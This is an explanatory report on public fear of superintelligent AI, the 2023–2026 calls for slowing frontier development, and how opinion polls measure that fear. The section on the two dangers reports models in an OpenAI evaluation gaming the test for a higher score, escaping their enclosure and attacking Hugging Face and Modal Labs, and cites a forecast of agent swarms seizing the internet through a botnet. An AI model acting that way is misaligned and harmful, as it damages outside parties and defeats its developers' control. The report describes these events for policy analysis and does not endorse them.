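# Public Fear of God-Like AI and Its Place in Policy on Frontier Development

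## What god-like AI means and how fear of it became a policy question

God-like AI is a popular name for superintelligence, artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train ever more capable models, and some of their leaders think they are close to building one. Polls in 2026 found that many people, and in some surveys most, think very capable AI could threaten humanity. In the same year, many of the people building it began to say so too. Governments now have to decide whether that fear should limit what the companies may build.

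### The terms

The phrase "god-like AI" comes from Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups and co-author of the annual State of AI Report. In an essay for the Financial Times in April 2023, he urged his own industry to slow down. He wrote that god-like AI could be "a force beyond our control or understanding" and could make humanity obsolete or destroy it. According to a summary by Longreads (2023), Hogarth wanted companies to spend more on alignment research (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend), collaborate instead of competing, and accept some government oversight. He later chaired the British government's AI Foundation Model Taskforce.

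Hogarth's phrase combines two separate ideas, ability far beyond the human level and escape from human understanding or control. The second idea makes fear part of the term's meaning. The word "superintelligence" refers only to the ability and leaves open whether people could control a system that had it.

Hogarth aimed his essay at the race towards artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which is a less demanding threshold than god-like AI. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) take AGI to mean AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a range of tasks, though they acknowledge that they have no very precise definition in mind. A system could meet that definition and still be no better than a competent professional at most things. But AGI could lead to god-like AI because AI research is one of those tasks. A system that can do AI research can help build a successor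 that does it better, and so on. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. If it runs fast, superintelligence could follow soon after AGI.

Fisher and Severini divide experts into "transformationalists", who think AGI will remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will do so. They argue that the split comes less from technical facts than from differing views of how technology has changed in the past and will change in future.

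Frontier development is the training of AI models more capable than any that exist, and only a small number of companies do it. Unlike AGI or superintelligence, it already exists. A legislature cannot inspect or license a god-like AI that nobody has built, so any rule meant to prevent one has to apply to frontier development.

### Two dangers, and why the companies still race

People who fear very capable AI usually fear one of two things. The first is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues something its makers did not ask for and nobody can stop or correct it in time. At the extreme, this is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or permanent loss of human control over the future.

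A small real case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models instead hacked the infrastructure around the test, escaped their enclosure and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) names a second victim, Modal Labs, and reports that the agents did all this to score higher on the evaluation.

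The damage was limited, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks that is the wrong thing to focus on. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's forecast, and even a botnet of that size would fall far short of causing human extinction. The incident itself supports the narrower claim that models already act outside their instructions in pursuit of a score and can escape an enclosure their developers built to hold them.

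The other danger is misuse, in which the system obeys a user who wants to do harm. Semafor reported that the dangers Amodei listed in a long essay in January 2026 included autocratic states using AI for repression and individuals using it to make biological weapons, as well as the possibility of AI itself seizing power. Anthropic gave a less speculative example on April 7, when it disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The same ability that helps defenders repair the software can help attackers break in.

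The two dangers can lead people to support opposite policies. Those who fear loss of control have a reason to want every developer to slow down, while those who mainly fear misuse by a hostile government have a reason to want their own side to build god-like AI first. Many people in the industry hold both fears, which partly explains why companies that acknowledge the dangers still race.

Amodei, an industry insider, argues that not building AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast would be reckless. He expects it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Commercial pressure also pushes labs to keep building. Axios described their position as a prisoner's dilemma, the standard game theory example of individually sensible choices that produce a bad joint result. Two labs might both prefer that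 both slow down. If the rival slows, the lab that keeps going wins the market. If the rival keeps going, the lab that slows loses its place, and the world is hardly safer because the rival builds the system anyway. Each lab therefore keeps going whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up in a race that neither wanted.

This account assumes that each lab considers falling behind worse than the danger its own speed adds. A lab that was sure the race would kill everyone would gain nothing by winning and ought to stop. Amodei agrees, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely. So the companies race partly because of competition and partly because they judge the risk manageable. Fisher and Severini add that the belief in transformative AI itself creates pressure to be first. The same belief also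 makes people afraid of god-like AI.

### From open letters to calls for a slowdown

The debate moved from specialists to a wide public in the spring of 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute on March 22, called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs would not do so quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. It pointed out that society had held back other technologies, such as human cloning. A week later, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture.

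The letter contained a political argument as well as a technical one. The signatories wrote that decisions about whether to risk losing control of civilisation should not fall to "unelected tech leaders". Because this argument is about who may decide, it would stand even if the danger turned out to be modest.

The labs did not pause, but on May 30 their leaders signed a statement that sounded graver. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced its single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei all signed, as did the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but Meta's leaders did not. The statement does not commit signatories to any particular measure, so a person could sign it and still oppose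 every rule proposed later.

Within two weeks António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cited the scientists' warnings when he proposed steps towards global governance of AI. Fisher and Severini think he made the experts sound more united than they were. Some observers also doubted the motives behind such warnings. The investor Marc Andreessen suggested that some chief executives raising the alarm stood to profit from regulation that would keep out new competitors. That suspicion is hard to rule out when an executive asks for rules in general terms, but it is less convincing when he asks for limits on the speed of his own company's work.

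Axios reported that on June 4, 2026, Anthropic openly asked for a way to pause AI development worldwide, the first frontier lab to do so. It also disclosed that its model Claude now wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code. Anthropic wanted the option to slow down but had not yet proposed using it. Quartz (2026) quoted Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark comparing the industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake.

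OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier companies, appeared a week later. Willison later gave the number of signatories as 1,324. The signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, saw "a real risk" that AI capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, since each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Altman, until then a leading advocate of speed, said that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording and that the attack had forced the company to pause its model training.

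By September the requests had become more direct. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer" (Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Amodei published his first *Pace the Frontier* essay on September 12, and leaders of other large AI companies added their support (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Policymakers' reactions were mixed (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*), and President Trump objected that a slowdown would help China.

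"Slowdown" refers to quite different requests. The 2023 signatories wanted training above a fixed level to stop. Amodei wants companies to keep training but to improve their models more slowly, with outside evaluators inside each company to check its safety work. He thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense at the time because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, and he asks what anyone would have done with the extra months. The signatories had proposed using them to write shared safety protocols and have independent experts audit them. The real disagreement is whether that work could have got far with GPT-4 as the main model to study.

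### What "fear" refers to

Headlines about public fear of AI tend to merge four attitudes. Risk perception is how likely and how bad a person judges a danger to be. Worry is how much the danger troubles them. A policy preference is what they want governments or companies to do. Salience is how much the issue matters to them compared with other issues, for instance when they vote.

Amodei, for example, combines high risk perception with almost no support for a halt. Few people in public life describe the near-term danger more starkly, yet he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A pollster who asked him only how dangerous AI is might well count him among the people who want a ban.

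The same gap appears in a small survey. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, questioned people at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Of the 89 who answered both before and after the talk, 93% agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but only 57% put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 40% or more. At least a third therefore called the risk a global priority while putting the chance of disaster below 40%. These views are consistent, since even a one-in-ten chance of extinction would justify a great deal of effort. People who chose to attend such a talk do not represent the public, but their answers show that we can infer little about how likely someone thinks extinction is from whether they call preventing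 it a priority.

Salience can also vary separately from the rest. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, spoke to the Associated Press for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). He mentioned the killer robots in the film *Terminator*, but his first concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, so a politician seeking his vote would do better to address that.

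### The question for policy

Should widespread public fear of god-like AI limit what companies may do in frontier development, and if so, how much weight should it have relative to other considerations? There are three main answers.

Public fear could act as a veto. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence comes close to this, since its signatories want a prohibition to stay in place until there is "strong public buy-in" as well as scientific consensus on safety. Or fear could be one input among several, which officials weigh against expert estimates, the benefits of AI and the behaviour of rivals. Amodei's remark that "society must have a say" fits this reading, though it leaves open how much influence society should have. Or fear could prompt officials to investigate, with the decision resting on what they find rather than on the fear itself. Governments that defer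 to technical experts, as Fisher and Severini say policy leaders often have, already treat fear roughly this way.

Treating public fear as a veto, a signal or an input to policy requires different evidence in each case. A veto depends on what people refuse to accept, so a high score on risk perception is not enough to trigger one, as Amodei's own case shows. A signal is useful only if public fear is at least somewhat related to the actual danger. Using fear as an input requires both kinds of evidence and a way to weigh them against the drawbacks of delay.

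Public fear of AI leads to effective regulation only if people who are afraid want something specific done and care enough to act on it, politicians respond, and the resulting law binds the laboratories. In the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported, about eight in ten US adults said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, but few thought either major party had an advantage on AI, so voters with that preference have no obvious way to express it.

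## How surveys turn fear into a percentage

A figure such as "63% of Americans" depends on a series of choices. A pollster decides whom to recruit, what to ask, which answers to offer and how to adjust the sample to resemble the population. Someone then decides which answers to add together for the headline. Any of these choices can shift the figure by a few points, and some can shift it by tens of points.

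Three American polls from 2026 produced very different figures on what sounds like the same subject. In a poll by the online magazine The Argument, 27% of voters called it likely that AI would cause human extinction, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). A September poll by the news organisation Politico found that about 63% of adults saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reported that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival.

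| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Respondents | What they judged | Answers that make up the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | May 29–June 3 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity will go extinct because of AI | Likely (27%) |
| Politico | September 13–15 | 2,064 adults, online | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Almost certain (17%), significant (20%), moderate (26%) |
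| Quinnipiac | Published September 30 | Adults nationwide | How concerned they are that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | Very concerned (38%), somewhat concerned (35%) |

The Argument shares its detailed tables only with subscribers, and its public summary leaves out the full question and the other answer options. In the Quinnipiac poll, the remaining respondents said they were not so concerned (14%) or not concerned at all (11%).

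News reports disagree about Politico's breakdown. A Turkish-language report by the news agency Anadolu said that a third of respondents, not 26%, called the risk moderate, which would bring the total who saw at least a moderate risk to about 70%. The 26% figure is better because it gives the 63% total in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). It also fits the party results. Among people who voted in 2024, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk, so the overall share could reach 70% only if everyone else was more alarmed than Harris's voters.

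### How much of the gap the wording could explain

Suppose a voter thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that AI will wipe out humanity. She would tell The Argument that extinction is not likely. She would probably tell Politico that the risk is moderate or significant, and she might well tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned. Only two of the three polls would count her as fearful, though her opinion is the same in all of them.

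Politico's results show how much the percentage depends on which answers the pollster counts. Only 17% of respondents chose "almost certain", and 37% chose either that or "significant". The Argument's 27% falls halfway between those figures. The two polls may therefore have measured much the same opinion, and the 36-point gap may exist because Politico also counted people who called the risk moderate.

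The 10-point gap between Politico and Quinnipiac could also come from differences in the questions. A person can be concerned about something she thinks improbable, and "could potentially threaten" is weaker than "destroy". People who gave no opinion may matter even more. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported that 22% of Politico's respondents saw a very small risk or none, which leaves about 15% in neither camp. If those people were unsure, 74% of the respondents with an opinion saw at least a moderate risk. That would close the gap with Quinnipiac, where only about 2% gave no answer and 74% of the rest were concerned. This explanation fails if the 15% chose a middle answer, such as a small risk.

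Events could also explain some of the gap, because some people may have become more afraid over the summer. The Argument finished polling seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and Politico began polling the day after Amodei published his call for a slowdown.

Polls from a single month avoid this problem. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In another YouGov poll that spring, 44% thought this outcome was very or somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, put a time limit on its questions and got much lower figures. It estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years.

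The 2023 figures run from 9% to 46%, a range about as wide as the gap between The Argument's and Politico's results. The pollsters used different panels, so wording was not the only difference. But the increase from 9% to 22% came from the same people in the same survey, and only the time limit changed. In YouGov's two results, however, switching from concern to likelihood made almost no difference. Wording could account for nearly all of the gap between the 2026 polls, but measuring its effect would require putting each of the three questions to a different random part of one sample.

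### Finding the people

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Quinnipiac University Poll aims for this by calling random telephone numbers. In a typical survey in May 2026, it interviewed 1,316 adults on landlines and mobile phones (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, uses a standing panel called AmeriSpeak and picks members at random for each survey. AP-NORC (2026) published the response rates for a survey of 1,165 adults in July. The recruitment rate for the panel was 24.9%, and 29.7% of the members invited to this survey completed it. Multiplying the two gives 7.4%, so even a careful probability sample misses more than nine in ten of the people the pollster set out to reach. The pollster has to assume that the people missed resemble the ones who answered.

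The AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans on advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It used opt-in panels, which are pools of people who volunteer for online surveys, so nobody knows what chance a given voter had of taking part.

Relying on volunteers is a particular concern in surveys about AI, because people who take surveys online may be more comfortable with technology than other people. Rethink Priorities checked for this in its sample of 2,444 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Adjusting for how often respondents used the internet barely changed the estimates. Infrequent users tended to be more concerned about AI, so the sample probably did not exaggerate public fear. The survey could not reach the roughly 7% of American adults who never go online.

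### Weighting and the margin of error

No sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters weight the responses. If people over 65 make up 20% of adults but only 10% of respondents, the pollster counts each of them double and everyone else slightly less. The AI Policy Institute weighted its sample by gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks.

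Rethink Priorities used a more elaborate method, multilevel regression and poststratification. It first estimated how answers varied with traits such as age, income, party and state, then predicted the answer for each combination of traits. Finally, it averaged the predictions, weighting each by that combination's share of US adults.

Both methods correct only for the traits they include. If volunteers in every age and education group are unusually keen on technology, weighting by age and education won't remove that bias.

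The margin of error describes how far a result would vary by luck if a pollster drew the sample again and again. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give some answer, the margin at the usual 95% level is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The margin of error is largest when *p* is one half. Pollsters usually quote that case, which simplifies to 0.98 ÷ √*n*. For the AI Policy Institute's 1,007 respondents, it is ±3.1 points.

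The institute states a margin of error of ±4.2 points, compared with ±3.09 for a simple random sample of the same size. Weighting probably explains the difference, because a result becomes less stable when some people count for much more than others. Statisticians measure this loss by the design effect, the variance of the actual estimate divided by the variance from a simple random sample of the same size. Variance is proportional to the square of the margin, so the institute's design effect is (4.2 ÷ 3.09)², or about 1.85. Its 1,007 interviews therefore provide about as much information as 544 interviews from a simple random sample.

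A design effect of 1.85 implies very uneven weights. By a standard approximation, doubling the weight of the over-65s in the example above would give only 1.1.

Few pollsters publish the design effect. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reports a design effect of 1.67 for a sample of 652, with a margin of error of ±4.97 percentage points, and the formula gives almost exactly the same margin. For other polls, a reader can calculate the design effect from the stated margin. The table includes the October AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported and AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026).

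| Poll (2026) | Respondents | Margin for a simple random sample | Stated margin | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | 1,007 | ±3.1 | ±4.2 | 1.85 |
| AP-NORC, July–August | 1,036 | ±3.0 | ±4.1 | 1.8 |
| AP-NORC, October | 2,140 | ±2.1 | ±2.9 | 1.9 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, May | 1,316 | ±2.7 | ±3.4 | 1.6 |
| Politico, September | 2,064 | ±2.2 | ±2.2 | 1.0 |

Politico's stated margin of error is the one for a simple random sample, so it doesn't account for weighting. With a design effect like the AI Policy Institute's, it would be about ±2.9 percentage points. A reader who compared only the stated margins would think Politico's poll was more precise than AP-NORC's October poll, which had slightly more respondents.

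The AI Policy Institute's poll and AP-NORC's summer poll have almost the same sample size and the same margin of error, but the margins do not mean the same thing. The formula for the margin assumes a random sample. AP-NORC selected people at random, although most did not respond. The institute's respondents volunteered, so its ±4.2 holds only if the weighted volunteers behave like a random sample. Otherwise, the result could be off by much more, and interviewing more volunteers would not help.

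In 2023 the institute paid YouGov to repeat a set of its questions, and the results were close. This is only partly reassuring, because YouGov also relies on a volunteer panel and used identical wording. The comparison could not reveal an error common to both panels or a slanted question.

Sampling error explains very little of the spread among the three polls on extinction. Even with a design effect of 1.85 for both The Argument and Politico, it would account for no more than about 4 of the 36 points between those two polls.

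### Asking the question

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, out of politeness or because agreeing takes less thought. Suppose 15% of respondents do this and the rest are evenly divided. A pollster will record 57.5% agreement whether the statement is "AI threatens humanity" or "AI does not threaten humanity."

This agreement bias probably inflates the AI Policy Institute's best-known results. Its three agree/disagree items on human control of AI drew between 82% and 86% agreement, while its other questions on federal oversight drew between 59% and 78% support. The questions differed in content as well as format, so the gap doesn't measure the bias. One of the three items also combined two claims, that the risk of losing control is serious and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it. A voter who accepted the danger but distrusted Congress could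 not answer accurately.

People's bias toward agreeing with survey statements has limits. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits, so many people will reject a statement they think is false. Pollsters can reduce the bias by giving half the sample the opposite statement, or by using a forced choice between two stated positions.

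The answers a survey offers matter as much as its question. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, asked voters which of four words or phrases came closest to their view of AI. In this survey for the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank, 36% chose "a big threat", 35% "concerning", 21% "intriguing" and 8% "exciting". These shares add up to 100%, which leaves no room for people who were neutral or did not know. The first two total 71%, which looks far more negative than the 56% of voters who told the AI Policy Institute that they were more concerned than excited. But the AI Policy Institute let people say they were neutral or unsure, and a quarter of them did. Among the rest, 76% were more concerned than excited, so the voters in this poll may have been more negative despite its lower headline figure.

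The order of answers can also affect the results, since some people pick whatever they see first. In its summer poll, AP-NORC showed half the sample the answers in reverse order so that any such preference would roughly cancel out.

Polls on AI are also open to doubt because the organisations that pay for them often want a particular policy and can influence the results through their choice of questions and wording. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against superintelligence, reported that half of Americans think advanced AI is very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". A person who expects companies to use proper safeguards could agree without expecting the harm.

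Toscano and Stone work for an organisation with a declared position against blocking state AI laws. They say they worded their questions as neutrally as possible, and note that several respondents complained of a bias towards the AI industry. Those complaints are weak evidence of neutral wording, since people who hate AI may see bias in a neutral question. The survey also compared anonymous quotations from public figures. Pope Leo XIV's statement that AI builders must cultivate moral discernment won 60% agreement, compared with 32% for Marc Andreessen's claim that AI may be the best thing civilisation has ever created. Few people object to moral discernment, while someone who quite likes AI could find Andreessen's praise excessive, so support for the two men's positions might differ by less than these percentages do.

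### Answers that people make up on the spot

Most people have never had to decide how likely AI is to end humanity. When a pollster asks, many will form an answer from whatever the question brings to mind. Rethink Priorities called such answers "pseudo-opinions" and worried that its own survey had collected some.

One comparison suggests that public opinion about AI is unsettled enough for a survey's design to change the result substantially. In early 2023, Monmouth University described AI to respondents as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% expected it to do more good than harm. A few months later, Rethink Priorities asked a similar question and estimated the share at 48%. Monmouth's description may have made people picture something hostile. Rethink Priorities also offered a finer scale of answers, which may have drawn people away from the middle option, which 46% of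 Monmouth's respondents had chosen.

Earlier questions in a survey can have a similar effect by bringing a danger to mind. Fox News warns that question wording and order, as well as sampling error, can influence the results of polls like the one in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026).

Extinction is especially hard to ask about because the probabilities that matter may be small. A 2% chance of human extinction would be very serious, but a respondent who believed that was the risk would struggle to place it on Politico's scale. She might call the risk very small because 2% is a small number, or significant because so much is at stake. Asking for a number causes other problems, because few people have any feeling for the difference between 1% and 0.1%, and some say 50% when they mean they have no idea.

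The top of the scale is just as hard to interpret. The 17% in Politico's survey who answered "almost certain" were responding to a question about a risk that AI *could* destroy humanity. Some of them may have been nearly sure that it will happen, and others only that it is possible.

Questions about concern don't require numerical answers, but they mix risk perception with worry. Rethink Priorities criticized YouGov's question for this, and the criticism applies equally to the question behind Quinnipiac's 73%. Rethink Priorities therefore asked about likelihood and worry separately and estimated that 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all about AI in daily life.

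Some respondents might play down a fear of extinction to avoid seeming unhinged, while others might exaggerate it to avoid seeming naive. To check whether people were hiding their views, Rethink Priorities also asked them to guess what percentage of Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely, on the theory that people speak more freely about others than about themselves. The median guess was 13% and the average 18%, compared with the 9% who held that view. People may have been slightly understating their own fear, or they may be poor at guessing what others think.

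### An attempt at a neutral question

Respondents often try to guess what answer the pollster wants and give it, which survey researchers call a demand effect. In 2023 YouGov asked in three different ways about the pause in AI development proposed in that spring's open letter, and between 58% and 61% of respondents supported it. One version mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, which could make support seem like the sensible answer.

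Rethink Priorities rewrote the question to say only that "some" technology leaders had signed, and added a short account of why others disagreed. With this wording, 51% of respondents were in support, 25% were opposed, 20% were neutral and 4% were unsure.

Rethink Priorities' rewording may have removed 7 to 10 points of inflated support. But one of YouGov's three versions also briefly stated the opposing view, and support was still 60%, so presenting the other side cannot explain the whole drop unless Rethink Priorities did it more persuasively. Leaving out the reference to 1,000 signatories may have mattered more, or the two samples may have differed. A cleaner test would give each version to a random half of one sample, as the AI Policy Institute did for several of its 2026 questions. Even at 51% support, twice as many people supported a pause as opposed it.

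### Which danger people have in mind

A general survey question about fear of AI groups together people who fear loss of control, misuse or unemployment. Rethink Priorities found that worry about AI correlated more strongly with expecting it to do more harm than good than with expecting extinction.

Quinnipiac's September poll compared two of these dangers. Asked which concerned them more, 52% of adults chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Another 12% had no opinion, and 2% said neither would harm humanity, an answer the interviewer did not offer.

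In the same poll, 73% of adults were concerned about a threat to human survival. Even if that group included everyone who chose autonomous agents as the greater worry, at least 40% of adults were concerned about survival but did not choose agents. So more than half of the 73% may have been thinking mainly of human misuse, or had no view on which danger was greater. Many of them may also fear rogue AI, since respondents were asked only which danger concerned them more. Still, a campaigner who cites the 73% as the share of people who fear losing control of AI is probably overstating that share.

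### From the total to the headline

Someone has to decide which answers to combine into a poll's headline percentage. Politico could have reported that 17%, 37% or 63% of Americans thought AI might destroy humanity, depending on how serious a risk it chose to count. Quinnipiac could have led with the 38% who were very concerned. Adding the milder answers is standard practice and not dishonest, but it produces a larger number by including the answers that are the weakest guide to what a person would do.

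Headline writers can then change the meaning further. Landymore's headline describes most Americans as "terrified", but it is based on Politico's finding that 63% see at least a moderate risk. Respondents who call a risk moderate have not said they are terrified, or even worried. The Argument's headline says 25% of voters think AI could end humanity and do not care. Those voters had called extinction likely, not just possible, and the only evidence that they did not care was that they left AI out of their two most important issues.

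Headlines can also understate a result. In an earlier Quinnipiac poll, 54% said AI will threaten humanity and 31% said it will help, but The Hill's headline, *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*, changed "will" to "could".

### Checks for reading a poll on AI risk

- Read the full question, and note whether it is about likelihood, concern or a policy. If the pollster has not published the question, treat the figure as a rough guide.
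- Look for a time limit. "Within ten years" and "ever" are different questions.
- Find the strongest answer on the scale and see how many people chose it.
- Check whether people could say that they were neutral or did not know. If one poll allowed this and another did not, compare only the respondents who took a side.
- Be wary of high agreement with a single statement, especially one that few people would want to reject.
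- Find out how the pollster recruited people and whether the stated margin allows for weighting. For volunteers, treat the margin as a minimum.
- See who paid, and look for a similar result from a pollster with no stake in the answer.
- Before reading a change between two polls as a change in opinion, make sure that both used the same question.

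## Who is afraid, in which countries, and how this has changed since 2023

In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026 the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was little changed among conservatives, at 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

Opinion in the country as a whole has changed much less. Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics, points out that few polls allow such comparisons over time. Four American pollsters have useful series, but only YouGov's includes a question about extinction.

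### The American trend

YouGov asks people how concerned they are that AI could wipe out humanity. In April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The share fell to 43% that November (YouGov, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023) and to 36% at the end of 2024, according to the trade website MarketingProfs. It then rose to 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June (YouGov, 2025), and to 45% in a survey that ended on April 2, 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

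Americans were therefore about as afraid of extinction in the spring of 2026 as they had been three years earlier. The dip in between was probably real, because the rise from 36% to 45% is well outside the margin of error. The recent surveys each had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of about 4 points, which makes the margin for the difference between any two of them about 5.5 points. Comparisons with 2023 are a little less reliable, because respondents in 2026 answered more than 20 other questions about AI before the one on extinction, and some of those questions listed AI's dangers.

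The September figures suggest that national concern has risen since April. If liberals make up about a quarter of adults, a 19-point rise among them would add about 5 points to the national figure, bringing it to around half. The estimate could be higher or lower depending on how concern changed among moderates.

The other three series are about AI in general. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% of adults thought AI did more harm than good. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. About half have chosen "more concerned than excited" every year since 2023. The Quinnipiac University Poll has asked only since April 2025 whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives.

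| Repeated question | Early result | Middle result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46%, April 2023 | 36%, late 2024 | 45%, April 2026 |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40%, 2023 | 31%, 2025 | 39%, 2026 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 52%, August 2023 | 50%, June 2025 | 52%, June 2026 |
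| AI will do more harm than good in own daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |

All three series that go back to 2023 ended within a point of where they began, so American fear of AI has not climbed steadily since then. The apparent trend depends heavily on the starting date, because the largest jump on record came just before or during the first of these polls. Between December 2022 and August 2023, the share who told Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited rose from 38% to 52%. A series that starts in 2025, like Quinnipiac's, begins near a low point and shows only the recent rise.

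Some of the rise in Quinnipiac's polling may also have come from people who previously had no opinion. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who expected more harm than good grew by 11 points. The share with no opinion fell by 7 points, from 18% to 11%, while the share who expected more good fell by only 4. These totals don't track individuals, but they give no sign that large numbers of enthusiasts turned against AI.

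Quinnipiac's result then hardly changed between March and September 2026, although OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack and several leading developers called for a slowdown during those months. These events did not make Americans noticeably more pessimistic about AI in their own lives, but the result does not show how they affected fear of catastrophe.

### Party and ideology

Since 2021, Republicans had been more likely than Democrats to tell Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI. By June 2025 the shares were about equal, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, according to Pew's analysis as reposted in *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026).

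In April 2026, Democrats and Republicans still reported similar levels of concern about human extinction from AI. YouGov found that 52% of Democrats, 48% of Republicans and 38% of independents were concerned. The survey included 362 Democrats and 309 Republicans, so the 4-point difference between them has a margin of error of about 10 points. Democrats may have been much more concerned than Republicans or no more concerned at all.

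The 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives in September looks like a real change, though some of it probably comes from comparing ideologies instead of parties. Both parties include moderates, so ideological gaps are usually wider than partisan ones. Other polls from that month also found a divide. Politico's poll found that Harris voters were 10 points more likely than Trump voters to see at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

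Democrats and Republicans differ more in how strongly they feel about AI than in whether it concerns them. In March 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned about AI. The gap was almost twice as wide for those who were very concerned, at 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans. A Republican politician therefore has many worried voters, but fewer who are likely to be angry if she does nothing.

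Conservatives are almost exactly as concerned about extinction from AI as they were in 2023. The gap between them and liberals opened because liberals became more concerned. Fear of AI would look much more like an ordinary partisan issue if conservatives' concern had fallen over the same period.

### Gender, education, race and use of AI

Women are more worried than men about AI in general. In a March Quinnipiac University poll, 87% of women and 73% of men were at least somewhat concerned. The AI Policy Institute found a similar gap in June, when 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited. Women and men are about equally concerned about extinction, at 46% and 45% in YouGov's April survey.

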